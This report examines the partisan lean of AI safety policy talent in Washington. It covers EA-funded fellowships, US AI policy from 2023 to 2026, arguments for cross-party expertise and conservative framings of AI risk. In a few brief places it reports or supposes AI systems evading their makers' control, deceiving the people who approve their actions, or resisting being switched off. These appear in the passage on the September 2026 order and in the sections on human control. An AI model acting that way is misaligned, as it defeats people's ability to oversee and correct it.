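# Partisan balance and political diversity in AI risk policy talent

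## How AI policy jobs are filled and what changed after the 2024 election

AI safety policy is government and advocacy work that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. The harms include misuse, such as a criminal using a model to break into a hospital's computers, and loss of human control over the systems themselves. The people who do this work in Washington came largely from left-leaning communities, but the offices that hire them change hands between Democrats and Republicans. People in the field, and its critics, now disagree about whether this mismatch matters and what to do about it.

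### Who does the work

Congressional staff write bills, prepare hearings and advise members on votes. Some work in a member's personal office. Others work for a committee, where the party that controls the chamber hires the majority staff and the other party hires a smaller minority staff. In the executive branch, most agency staff, such as the engineers who test AI models at the Commerce Department, are career civil servants who keep their posts when the presidency changes hands. The president's team chooses the political appointees above them, who normally leave when the administration does. Think tank researchers publish proposals and brief officials from outside government, and some take government jobs when their party wins.

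People with technical knowledge of AI are scarce in all the government posts. Federal hiring is slow, the pay is poor compared with industry, and fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates enter government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment for donors by Founders Pledge. Both parties have complained about this lack of expertise. Founders Pledge quotes Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI, and Antony Blinken, then the Democratic secretary of state, making a similar complaint more politely.

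Privately funded placement fellowships in AI filled part of the gap. They work much like the fellowships that the American Association for the Advancement of Science has run since 1973 to put scientists in congressional offices. An outside organization selects experts, teaches them how Washington operates, helps them find a host office, and pays them or arranges their pay for a fixed term. The office gets a specialist it could not otherwise have hired, and the fellow gets a first job in policy and contacts who may lead to another.

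Much of the money for the AI version, and many of the people, came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways to do the most good. Some of its members concluded early on that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe and that hardly anyone was working to prevent one. The movement's largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 it gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, and in 2021 it set up a technology policy fellowship. Remco Zwetsloot, a researcher from the Georgetown center, founded the Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022, and Horizon took over the fellowship with Open Philanthropy's support.

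The policy talent pipeline consists of fellowships like this one and the training programs, grants and first jobs around them. By the time Founders Pledge assessed Horizon, it had placed more than 50 fellows in the House and Senate, the departments of State, Commerce, and Health and Human Services, and think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment. Every fellow had found a placement, and everyone who had completed the program had stayed in policy or public service. These results are good, but they come from an organization that was recommending Horizon to donors, and Founders Pledge itself thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. The placements are evidence that offices wanted the fellows, but they don't show what the fellows did there. Founders Pledge also counted Horizon's bipartisan advisory board among its strengths, while journalists who looked into Horizon from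 2023 onward saw the same chain of funding as a channel of influence.

A pipeline of this kind can acquire a political lean without anyone intending it. EA grew up at selective universities and among technology workers in the San Francisco Bay Area, where there are few Republicans, and people who recruit through acquaintances tend to find people like themselves.

### Four terms that people confuse

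A field has *partisan balance* when each party trusts some of the people in it, whatever the overall ratio. A field of ninety Democrats and ten Republicans could have it if Republican offices listened to the ten. The Public First network, which campaigns for AI safety rules with money from the AI company Anthropic and some of its staff, works on this principle. Its Jobs and Democracy arm backs Democrats and its Defending Our Values arm backs Republicans, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups in AI politics.

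*Bipartisan* work has the support of members of both parties, who keep their party identities. In 2025, for example, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced models to federal evaluation.

*Nonpartisan* work does not favor any party or require a party identity. The standard example is the Congressional Research Service, whose analysts write briefings for any member of Congress.

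*Political diversity* is variety of outlook within a group, which only roughly follows party lines. Two of the six factions on Gage's list are on the right. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want fast AI development and light regulation. The populist right, Gage's "MAGA Populists", distrusts large technology companies, and its voters have turned against the data centers that the tech right wants to build. A think tank that hired one person from each of these two factions would gain some political diversity but no partisan balance, because Democrats would see neither hire as one of their own. A Democrat and a Republican who both came up through EA and agree on nearly everything about AI would provide partisan balance but very little political diversity. *Political homogeneity* means that nearly all members of a group share one political outlook.

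Experts on the subject also use these words interchangeably. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in the government's AI posts. The two terms call for different hiring plans, because a nonpartisan expert is supposed to be acceptable to any president, while a bipartisan team needs at least one member whom the new president's people already consider a friend.

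### Federal priorities from 2023 to 2026

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to notify the government of their training runs and share safety test results. The order also directed agencies to recruit AI specialists quickly, which increased demand for the people the talent pipeline was producing. Days later, his administration announced the AI Safety Institute, a small unit within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. The institute tested models under voluntary agreements with their makers. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from Biden's White House, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was a researcher with ties to effective altruism.

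Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet, later described the policies he had ended as "overreaching and harmful." Kelly left in February 2025. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety."

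The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. The administration's website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, lists its three pillars as accelerating innovation, building AI infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. Deregulation was the main theme, but Trump's advisers kept the center and wanted it to evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks. Specialists in testing models for dangerous abilities therefore still had something to offer a Republican administration, at least if they could describe their work as security.

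The administration also tried to curb state AI laws. The Senate had refused to preempt, or override, these laws in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to strike a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold certain federal funds from states with "onerous" ones. A president cannot void a state law by executive order, so much depends on the courts. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, expected legal hurdles and called the order's full impact uncertain.

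By March 2026 the center had five focus areas, which its chief of staff presented in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026). They were adoption of AI across the American economy, adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection of American AI from adversaries; loss of human control was not on the list.

Then Trump moved part of the way back toward testing. In May he postponed a signing ceremony because he feared that such a policy could weaken America's lead in AI, but he signed an order less than two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Under the order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), officials measure the cyber capabilities of AI models in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered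 frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The whole procedure is voluntary, and one clause states that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. Officials finished the detailed framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

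On September 29, after alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, the White House presented another executive order and a voluntary safety accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). Trump also announced that he would officially rename AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). The center's name changed to match, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial systems.

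CAISSI is formally a unit of NIST, and so of the Commerce Department, but whom it reports to in practice is less clear. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a story in The Information. They would answer to two Trump appointees, Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The same month Trump made Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, the administration's "AI czar". But on November 8 the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the administration had asked CAISSI's officials to report informally to a White House office.

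The center is small for the attention it gets, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, as ABC News noted. It also has no permanent director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now does the job as well. The center has stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, though NIST is collecting comments until February 22, 2027, on the center's draft guide to evaluating "uplift", meaning how much AI adds to what people can do. Some critics fear that the White House will mute inconvenient findings. Others expect that being closer to the president will bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. For hiring, this means that technical jobs that began at a standards agency are now much closer to the president's political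 team.

### Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms. They have 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still uncalled on December 4, as Lee reported in *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (2026). No party has had a House majority that large since the 1990 elections. Democrats will also have a 56–44 Senate majority, counting independents who caucus with them, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries is in line to become speaker of the House. Democratic senators chose Chuck Schumer as majority leader on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

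Democrats will hire the majority staff of the committees in both chambers because they hold the majority in each, and Republicans will hire the minority staff. Trump keeps the executive branch until January 2029, so Republicans will also go on choosing the appointees who run the agencies. Neither party can pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, four more than the Democrats have, and Democrats also lack the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a veto.

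People who have considered the political lean of AI safety staff draw five different conclusions. Some want to build expertise in both parties, so that whichever wins an election has competent people to appoint. Some conservatives would rather lead the work themselves, based on their own concerns and in their own words, than join someone else's movement. Critics of the EA-funded network distrust the whole network and see its fellowships as a way for donors to place allies in government, whatever the fellows' party. Another group would ally openly with the left, because it finds politicians there most willing to regulate AI companies. Others want to avoid partisanship and rely on experts who can serve any administration.

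## The case for building expertise in both parties

The argument for building expertise in both parties has six premises: power alternates between the parties; each party fills political jobs with its own people; most laws need votes from both; each party repeals policies identified with the other; an issue identified with one party loses half its audience; and a politically mixed group catches more of its own errors. The first four, which concern Washington, are easier to check than the last two, which concern audience and judgment, but all six face objections.

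### Elections and appointments

Power changes hands more often than it used to. The House, the Senate or the White House flipped in 11 of the 13 elections since 2000, compared with five of the last 13 elections of the twentieth century, according to a count by the journalist Ron Brownstein cited in Political Wire's *Rapid Changes in Power Is the New Normal* (2026). The Democratic victory in November 2026 added another flip. Between 1900 and 2000, such flips never came in more than two elections in a row, according to a CNN analysis quoted in Political Wire's *Yet Another Change Election* (2026). Neither party has held the presidency for longer than eight years since the 1992 election (Fiorina, *Historical Context*, 2024).

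Averages over many administrations matter less if the decisive events fall within one. Staff of AE Studio, a company that works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), made this argument in *Making a conservative case for alignment* in November 2024. They wrote that Trump might well be president when AI matched the full range of human abilities, so anyone who cared about alignment had to work with Republicans, whatever they thought of them. This is a good reason to recruit Republicans, but it is a bet on the party in office, and by the same reasoning an advocate in 2021 should have ignored them. In *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (2025), Anton Leicht doubted that only the next few years count. He argued that even if very advanced AI arrived by 2028, governments would still have to decide how to deploy it and what to do about jobs and the balance of power between countries. He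 made an exception for a future in which AI systems improve themselves so quickly that later policy hardly matters. Republicans went on to lose Congress after two years, so a bet on them alone would have failed there.

*Should EAs be more welcoming to thoughtful and aligned Republicans?*, from around 2020, makes an early version of the talent argument, based on who gets hired into government. It expects about half of future administrations to be Republican and repeats a rule of thumb that political appointees fill roughly the top five levels of an American government department. It argues that if the only EAs in politics were Democrats and nonpartisan officials, their ideas would not reach the people in charge during Republican years. The rule of thumb is hearsay, from a writer who claimed to know no more about policy than a layman who had once lived in Washington. But Trump's second term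 fits the premise about hiring. Leicht's *The Devil You Know* says that the tech right offered the president expert talent and commercial ties, and that a few of its members at the Commerce Department and the White House came to make the important decisions on technology.

But the premise is strongest for the top jobs. Career civil servants hold many of the government's AI jobs, and Leicht thinks a reputation for independent expertise is worse than being a political insider but much better than being an outsider. A party label also doesn't guarantee trust, since a conservative who came up through EA may be registered with the party but have no connections in it.

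### Votes, repeals and the co-sponsor rule

From January 2027, Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass most bills in the Senate, and Trump will be able to veto whatever passes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the veto because it should force Democrats toward lighter rules than many of them want. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Flood* that for a bill to get 60 votes under a divided government, the case for AI safety "must be available in all languages", so that every member can explain it to the voters back home. For that, offices in both parties need staff who understand the bill well enough to defend it in their own party's terms.

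Some advocates apply this premise as a rule and endorse a bill only if it has co-sponsors from both parties. If one party refuses, the rule is that advocates should keep talking to its members and have the text ready for a crisis, but should not seek an order from a friendly president instead. By this standard, Biden's 2023 order was a mistake, because an executive order has no co-sponsors. The order could reduce the danger only a little, because a company could report an alarming test result and still release the model. Stricter measures would have needed a law, and therefore the votes of Republicans whom the order had annoyed. Defenders of the order reply that nobody expected Congress to act soon, and that a company that has to report a problem has a strong reason to fix it.

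The best objection to the co-sponsor rule is that it lets either party veto what safety advocates may support. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in September 2026 that it was unclear whether senators would even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. An advocate who expects dangerous systems within a year or two may not have time for such a delay.

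Bipartisan co-sponsors also don't guarantee support from the safety movement. In 2026 Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have written the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law and strengthened the government's testing center. In exchange, it would have preempted many state AI laws. The draft met the co-sponsor rule, but Leicht, who liked it, describes how prominent safety groups rejected it over preemption, and how Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan.

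Biden's order is also the standard example of a policy that one party owned and the other repealed. Leicht expects the next Democratic president to do the same to Trump's AI orders, because polarized parties want to undo each other's work. But a president can cancel any executive order alone, however popular it is, while repealing a law usually takes 60 Senate votes. The repeal may therefore be better evidence that executive orders are easy to undo than that policies owned by one party are. Much of the technical work also survived the change of party, since Trump's officials kept the testing center and Trump later signed his own order on early government access to advanced models.

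### Audience and judgment

Climate change is the usual example of a cause that acquired a party label. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI safety community, describes support from both parties as "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. Climate activists had about as universal a message as possible, yet the issue still polarized. The essay attributes this partly to industries threatened by carbon taxes and drilling limits, which could pay to make the cause look left-wing, and partly to the remedies, because the left already wanted regulation, international coordination and constraints on business. It argues that activists then made the problem worse by taking positions on other causes. To avoid the same outcome, the essay recommends that safety organizations endorse nobody, except perhaps on AI safety itself, that people in public-facing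 safety jobs keep their other opinions private, and that the movement cultivate champions on both the left and the right.

The essay's account of how climate policy became polarized weakens the case for using hiring to prevent the same thing in AI safety. If industry money and the nature of the remedies polarized climate policy, they could do the same to AI safety no matter how many conservatives hold fellowships. Some people in the field expect AI to become a partisan issue as soon as enough voters care about it. Partisan balance would still help then, though the benefit would be more modest than preventing polarization. A party that generally opposes regulation can make exceptions, but someone its leaders trust has to argue for them.

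The argument that politically uniform groups are prone to errors rests mostly on experience so far. Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio thinks that most EAs do not really understand how Republicans think, even when they believe they do, and that their plans are worse for it. He argues that conservatives in the movement do understand its left-leaning majority, because they could not get by there otherwise. His argument is plausible for political errors, such as choosing a message that Republican offices will find offensive. It is much less clear that a Republican would spot a flaw that Democrats had missed in a test of a model's hacking skills, particularly if they had all learned the subject on the same fellowship. People with different technical training may do more to catch errors like that.

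### Illustration: one hundred trained people

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose a talent pipeline trains 100 people, each of whom identifies with party A or party B, and the parties hold power for equal lengths of time. Half of those who identify with the ruling party get government jobs, and 5 percent of the others do.

| Split (A/B) | Jobs when A rules | Jobs when B rules | Average jobs | Average value (square root of jobs) |
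|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 47.75 | 7.25 | 27.5 | 4.80 |
| 80/20 | 41 | 14 | 27.5 | 5.07 |
| 60/40 | 32 | 23 | 27.5 | 5.23 |

The 95/5 pipeline places about 48 people under one party and 7 under the other, and the 60/40 pipeline places 32 and 23. The average is 27.5 either way, because each person, regardless of party, has a 50 percent chance of a job half the time and a 5 percent chance the other half. Balance is therefore better only if each additional placement is worth less than the one before, or if the worst case matters as well as the average.

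Both conditions are plausible. The first AI specialist on a committee staff probably changes more than the tenth. Leicht similarly assumes that campaign money is very useful until a politician has a workable message on AI safety, but that further millions add little. He cites a 2026 Democratic primary in New York, which Alex Bores, a champion of AI safety, lost despite $19 million in support. In the worst case, where a crisis comes while party B is in power, seven people may be too few.

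One simple way to represent diminishing returns is to make the value of a group equal to the square root of its size, so that four times as many placements are worth only twice as much. The 60/40 pipeline is then worth about 9 percent more than the 95/5 one, and the 80/20 pipeline almost 6 percent more, so most of the gain comes before the parties are close to equal.

If people from party B are scarce, they will probably cost more to find. With a fixed budget, the 60/40 pipeline loses its lead once a recruit from party B costs a little over one and a half times as much as one from party A. At twice the cost, a budget that could train 95 people from party A and 5 from party B trains only 45 and 30 under the 60/40 split, and the 60/40 pipeline falls about 6 percent behind. It still places about 17 people when party B rules, compared with 7 for the 95/5 pipeline. A funder who cared only about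 the worst case would prefer the 60/40 split until party B's recruits cost ten times as much. Whether balance is worth funding therefore depends heavily on how much weight a funder gives to the years with the fewest placements.

Under divided government the shortage remains, but it affects one branch at a time instead of the whole government while one party is in power. If half the jobs are in Congress and half in the executive branch, and each party controls one branch, the 95/5 pipeline fills about 24 jobs in the branch that party A controls and fewer than 4 in the other.

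### Balance as insurance and balance as persuasion

In the illustration, balance works as insurance. The pipeline trains real Democrats and Republicans before anyone knows which party will win, and each group is useful when its own party needs staff. Many people who recommend balance instead mean that existing organizations, most of them left-leaning, should rework their arguments to persuade the party in power.

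*Aligning AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration* is a clear example of persuasion. It advises favoring projects that serve both AI safety and American interests, such as closer monitoring of the semiconductor supply chain, which could reduce chip smuggling to China and give the government more capacity to oversee AI. It says new projects should at least not work explicitly against American security or economic interests.

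AE Studio presented alignment to Republican lawmakers and staff as a conservative project, and reported that once people grasped the technical facts, they began to suggest remedies of their own, including more money for the AI Safety Institute. But it also asked for "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)" to do the explaining. The evidence is AE Studio's own account of its meetings, and it disclosed that it does the kind of research it recommended. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, argued in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* that Trump and his party were far better placed than the Democrats to take major AI risks seriously.

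Leicht objects mainly to persuasion. In 2025 he wrote that Republican officials notice when an organization that spent years arguing for regulation from the left suddenly talks about American supremacy, and that they then stop treating its staff as neutral experts. Democrats notice too, and when they return to power they may regard the same people as traitors. He thought these organizations would most likely fail to change Republican policy and also lose the Democrats' support. An organization that tests every proposal against the current Congress will also throw out some that the next one might have passed.

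In the illustration, persuasion is an attempt to raise the 5 percent placement rate. If that rate rose to 15 percent, the 95/5 pipeline would place about 17 people under party B without recruiting any new conservatives, which explains the appeal. Leicht warns that the attempt may leave the 5 percent rate unchanged and lower the 50 percent rate.

Insurance mostly avoids these problems, since nobody has to convert. In *The Flood*, Leicht recommends that political donors take a similar approach by supporting separate organizations, each credible to a different camp, whose successes and failures don't depend on one another. He accepts that these organizations will sometimes fight each other. His opponents would rather put everything behind one strategy. They argue that the movement should stay allied with labor unions and child safety groups, because Democrats will drive technology regulation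 and no Democrat can build a majority against those groups. Leicht takes this argument seriously but thinks it overrates what additional money can achieve.

But this expertise has to be in place before a new administration arrives. Leicht considers the period just after an administration takes office about the worst time to seek its favor, and he expects new organizations to need time in Washington, trusted senior staff and tested messages before they are useful. People who hope to fill jobs in January 2029 would have to start well before the 2028 election, and at least some of them would be preparing to work for a candidate who loses.

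## How conservatives describe the risks of AI

A Republican who defends an AI safety bill to her constituents needs reasons that make sense in her own party. Many conservatives think they already have such reasons, because they believe AI threatens things conservatives have always wanted to protect, and that conservatives should therefore lead on the issue. They share some worries with AI safety researchers, though they describe them differently, and have others that would remain even if AI never caused a catastrophe.

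The National Conservatism Conference, or NatCon, is an annual meeting of the nationalist right, and JD Vance made his name partly through speeches there. About 1,200 people, including many administration staff, registered for the September 2025 conference in Washington. UnHerd (2025) noted that admirers of the technology industry spoke as well as its critics, though the critics were far more numerous. One admirer, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, likened technology founders to the Founding Fathers.

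One of them, a psychology professor, gave a talk on superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all of humanity. He argued that it would ruin survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with human extinction, but he had found that many people dismiss it as speculative or distant, so he spent most of the talk on the AI industry's own best case, in which everybody lives. Even then, he said, machines would take every job and families would depend on welfare paid for by AI companies. Children would learn Bay Area values from artificial tutors, young people would prefer artificial partners to spouses, and engineers would worship what they had built. He compared superintelligent systems to immigrants who would never assimilate, and asked why an administration so concerned with physical borders neglected digital ones. He proposed a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence,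 enforced by treaties, and a campaign to make building it shameful.

The professor's argument is the conservative case closest to the usual concern about catastrophic risk. But he already belonged to the AI safety community, so his talk is better evidence that the community's arguments can be put in conservative terms than that conservatives reach the same conclusions on their own. Senator Josh Hawley, who spoke at the same conference and shared many of the professor's premises, asked for much less than a ban.

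### Inherited institutions and human control

AE Studio's 2024 post *Making a conservative case for alignment* argues that keeping AI under human control is a conservative aim in the most basic sense, because conservatives preserve the institutions and achievements they inherited, and an AI system that nobody could control might destroy all of them. The post proposes a research program by government and industry on the scale of the Manhattan Project. AE Studio prefers this to restrictive regulation and maintains that it would not require slowing progress or ending open-source AI.

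AE Studio's fear is the usual one in AI safety, but its remedy depends on a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the methods that make a system safer also make it more capable. AE Studio hoped this would prove true, so that companies would adopt the methods without being told to. It expected a Republican government to refuse safety measures that greatly reduced capability. If the methods do reduce capability and the government does refuse to require them, the research program could produce excellent methods that no company has to use. A conservative who wants above all to avoid irreversible losses might then prefer the slower progress that AE Studio tried to avoid asking for.

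"Human control" also has a second meaning on the right, which concerns moral authority. *Human Flourishing in the Age of AI*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, draws on Catholic teaching and says humans should always be "the deciders". A hospital that lets software choose which patients to treat has given up control in this sense, even if any nurse could unplug the machine. AI safety researchers worry more about a system that people want to switch off but cannot. Requiring human approval of each important decision would help the hospital's patients, but would do less against a system able to deceive the person giving approval.

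### National security and rivalry with China

AE Studio argued that an out-of-control American AI system would threaten American sovereignty as much as a Chinese one would, and that the United States should therefore lead in safety as well as capability. Humans First, a group chaired by the Trump supporter Amy Kremer, takes a more restrictive approach. It wants stronger guardrails on AI, and in October 2026 it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that proposed export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*).

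In April 2026, the America First Policy Institute accused Chinese developers of stealing and sabotaging American AI to avoid falling hopelessly behind. Better protection against theft would help the United States keep its lead. It would also reduce catastrophic risk, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

Conservatives disagree about what rivalry with China means for AI policy. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, support selling advanced chips to Chinese customers. Scholars at the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, who are otherwise friendly to AI, oppose it, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (2026). Trump has used the rivalry as a reason to reject regulation. Basu (2026) reported in *I am the Hoax Buster* that in September 2026 Trump dismissed fears of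 an AI takeover as a "hoax" and argued that any slowdown would squander America's lead. In *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*, an essay in The American Conservative, Nicastro (2026) described "beat China" as the "master rationale" of Trump's camp.

Critics had warned that talk of a race would speed it up, because officials who believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI first will dominate the century will see any safety measure that takes time as helping China. A commenter on AE Studio's post compared the two countries to drivers playing chicken, each sure that he could swerve in time. Another expected the party more hostile to China to handle AI worse because of that hostility. Trump's posts two years later are good evidence for the critics, although he disliked regulation anyway and might have found another argument against it.

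One reply is that hawks can make deals, as Ronald Reagan did when he negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union. A president with a reputation for toughness can sign a treaty that would politically ruin a president seen as soft. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because missiles are easier to count than AI training runs and the Soviet Union was liberalizing at the time.

Whether the rivalry with China helps or hurts AI safety depends largely on which policy it is used to justify. Export controls slow China down without speeding up any American company, so they could leave more time for safety work. Refusing all regulation until America has won uses up that time. AE Studio's version of the argument at least gives a reason to use a lead for safety work, because a lead is worth little to a country that can't control what it has built.

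The psychology professor rejected the idea of an AI race between the US and China. In an ordinary arms race, each country is better off building the weapon whatever the other does. But he thought superintelligence would destroy the country that built it too, so neither government would want to cheat on a ban once its leaders understood this.

His argument depends on how likely officials think loss of control is, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose China has stopped, and an American official values being the only country with superintelligence at 100, a world in which nobody has it at 50, and loss of control at −1,000. If she puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent, building it is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so she keeps to the ban. If she puts the chance at 1 percent, building it is worth 89, so she cheats. With these values, she switches at about 4.5 percent.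 The professor's own estimate was well over 50 percent, but a ban would also need people with much lower estimates to comply.

AE Studio reported that national security and American leadership were themes that "consistently resonated with conservatives". This was an impression from meetings in which the same people chose the message, delivered it as fellow conservatives and judged the response. A proper test would randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to hear about China, family life, catastrophe or none of these, then compare their support for the same policy. AE Studio's meetings can't separate the effect of the message from the effect of a messenger whom Republicans trusted. That distinction matters for spending because Public First Action announced a $15 million project in July 2026 to build conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action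 launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### Children, work and human dignity

Many religious and populist conservatives say AI is already causing harm. Brad Littlejohn, an adviser to the socially conservative Alliance for a Better Future, told The American Conservative that AI was "already inflicting clear harms on the children, workers, and communities in its path." He compared its unconstrained development to a runaway train.

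Hawley gave this view a religious foundation at NatCon. He began with Gilgamesh, the mythical king who searches for a plant that will make him immortal, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. Hawley thinks the leaders of Silicon Valley are on the same quest. He sees transhumanism, the belief that technology should carry people beyond the limits of body and mind, as contempt for ordinary people, who live by their bodies and their labor. He argued that people are creatures, not gods, and that their limits teach them humility and compassion.

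Hawley argues that a man who can't find work can't support a wife or children, so he would reserve most jobs for humans. He thinks only humans should drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents. He also wants technical standards to prevent harmful conversations between chatbots and minors, and serious consideration of age checks.

Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that promotes marriage and family life, attacked the administration's priorities more directly. He told the conference that beating China and growing the economy were a barren purpose if parents had to sacrifice a happier future for their children. He also recommended learning from labor unions, which have long experience of technological change. He suggested that Trump could unite unions and the right, an idea few conservative gatherings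 would have welcomed a generation ago.

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, gave religious critics a text with much more authority than a senator's speech. The pope warned that an industry in which a few companies control a powerful technology could become a new Tower of Babel. He contrasted Babel with Nehemiah's rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which families and trades shared the work (Fortune, 2026). *Pope Leo’s Message in ‘Magnifica Humanitas’* (2026), a column in the conservative Daily Signal, praised his criticism of people who "interpret progress as the overcoming of human limits." A writer in Compact thought the encyclical was too mild because it treated the development of AI as the natural course of events.

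People who worry about human dignity don't always worry about losing control of AI. The Daily Signal column uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, in which a computer follows rules for handling symbols without understanding them, to conclude that AI has no intentions or moral agency. It doesn't follow that such a machine will never act against people, because a program that understands nothing can still select actions that achieve a goal, including actions that get around the people in its way.

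Joe Allen, who worked on Steve Bannon's *War Room* program and helped conceive Humans First, warns Christians that transhumanists want human invention to supersede God's creation. But he has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. He thinks the people he calls "doomers" exaggerate, although he found enough in their warnings to want to build a movement with them.

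### Concentrated corporate power

Hawley described the technology of the past twenty years as a one-way transfer of power "from us to them." His examples were phones that addict children, platforms that record every click, and algorithms that sell people's attention. In this view, AI would give the same companies still more power. Bannon says this leads to "technofeudalism," a society in which rich technologists rule everyone else.

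Hawley would make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine. He would give people property rights in certain kinds of data and let them sue companies that take it. He would also repeal Section 230, which protects internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. Finally, he wants the government to inspect all the most advanced AI systems, which is close to what AI safety advocates want for their own reasons.

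In May 2026, Humans First organized a letter from more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including Bannon. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* reports that they asked the White House to require a government review of the most powerful models before release and objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* reports that about three dozen church leaders signed the letter. Trump's June 2 order provided for early access, but only if a company agreed.

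A conservative may distrust an AI company because it is rich, and a researcher may distrust it because its model might escape control, but both can support inspections of the company. They may still disagree about how many companies there should be, because the conservative has reason to prefer many small companies, while a few large ones are easier to inspect.

Some AI safety advocates also question how long the populists' anger would last. Part of it is about chatbots expressing left-wing opinions, which a company could address by giving its chatbot right-wing ones. Most of Hawley's demands would still apply after such a change, since AI can replace truck drivers whatever its political opinions. The doubt applies more strongly to conservatives who mainly object to bias.

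### States' rights and the fight over preemption

Hawley's last demand at NatCon was that Congress let states act until it passes its own laws. He said the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected two months earlier, could have invalidated state laws on pornography and child safety online. He accused the moratorium's conservative supporters of trying "to destroy the very concept of federalism that they cherish".

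People worried about catastrophe can invoke states' rights to defend the rules some states have written for the most advanced models, but the same principle also protects state AI laws that conservatives dislike. *An America First Federal AI Framework*, from the America First Policy Institute, proposes that Congress distinguish protections such as child safety and transparency from "Colorado-style ideological mandates". The think tank wants federal standards to replace the patchwork of state rules, which it believes cedes ground to China. A conservative can therefore support many of Hawley's protections and still want Washington to override some state AI laws.

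The tech right and the populist right clash most directly over federal preemption of state AI laws. The tech right wants one permissive set of rules for the whole country because it thinks constraining American companies helps Chinese ones. The populist right sees preemption as a favor to Big Tech that takes away the only protection families have until Congress acts. In 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt "cumbersome" state AI laws, in a package that also included new protections for children, according to a summary by the accounting firm KPMG. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte's draft bill would have limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

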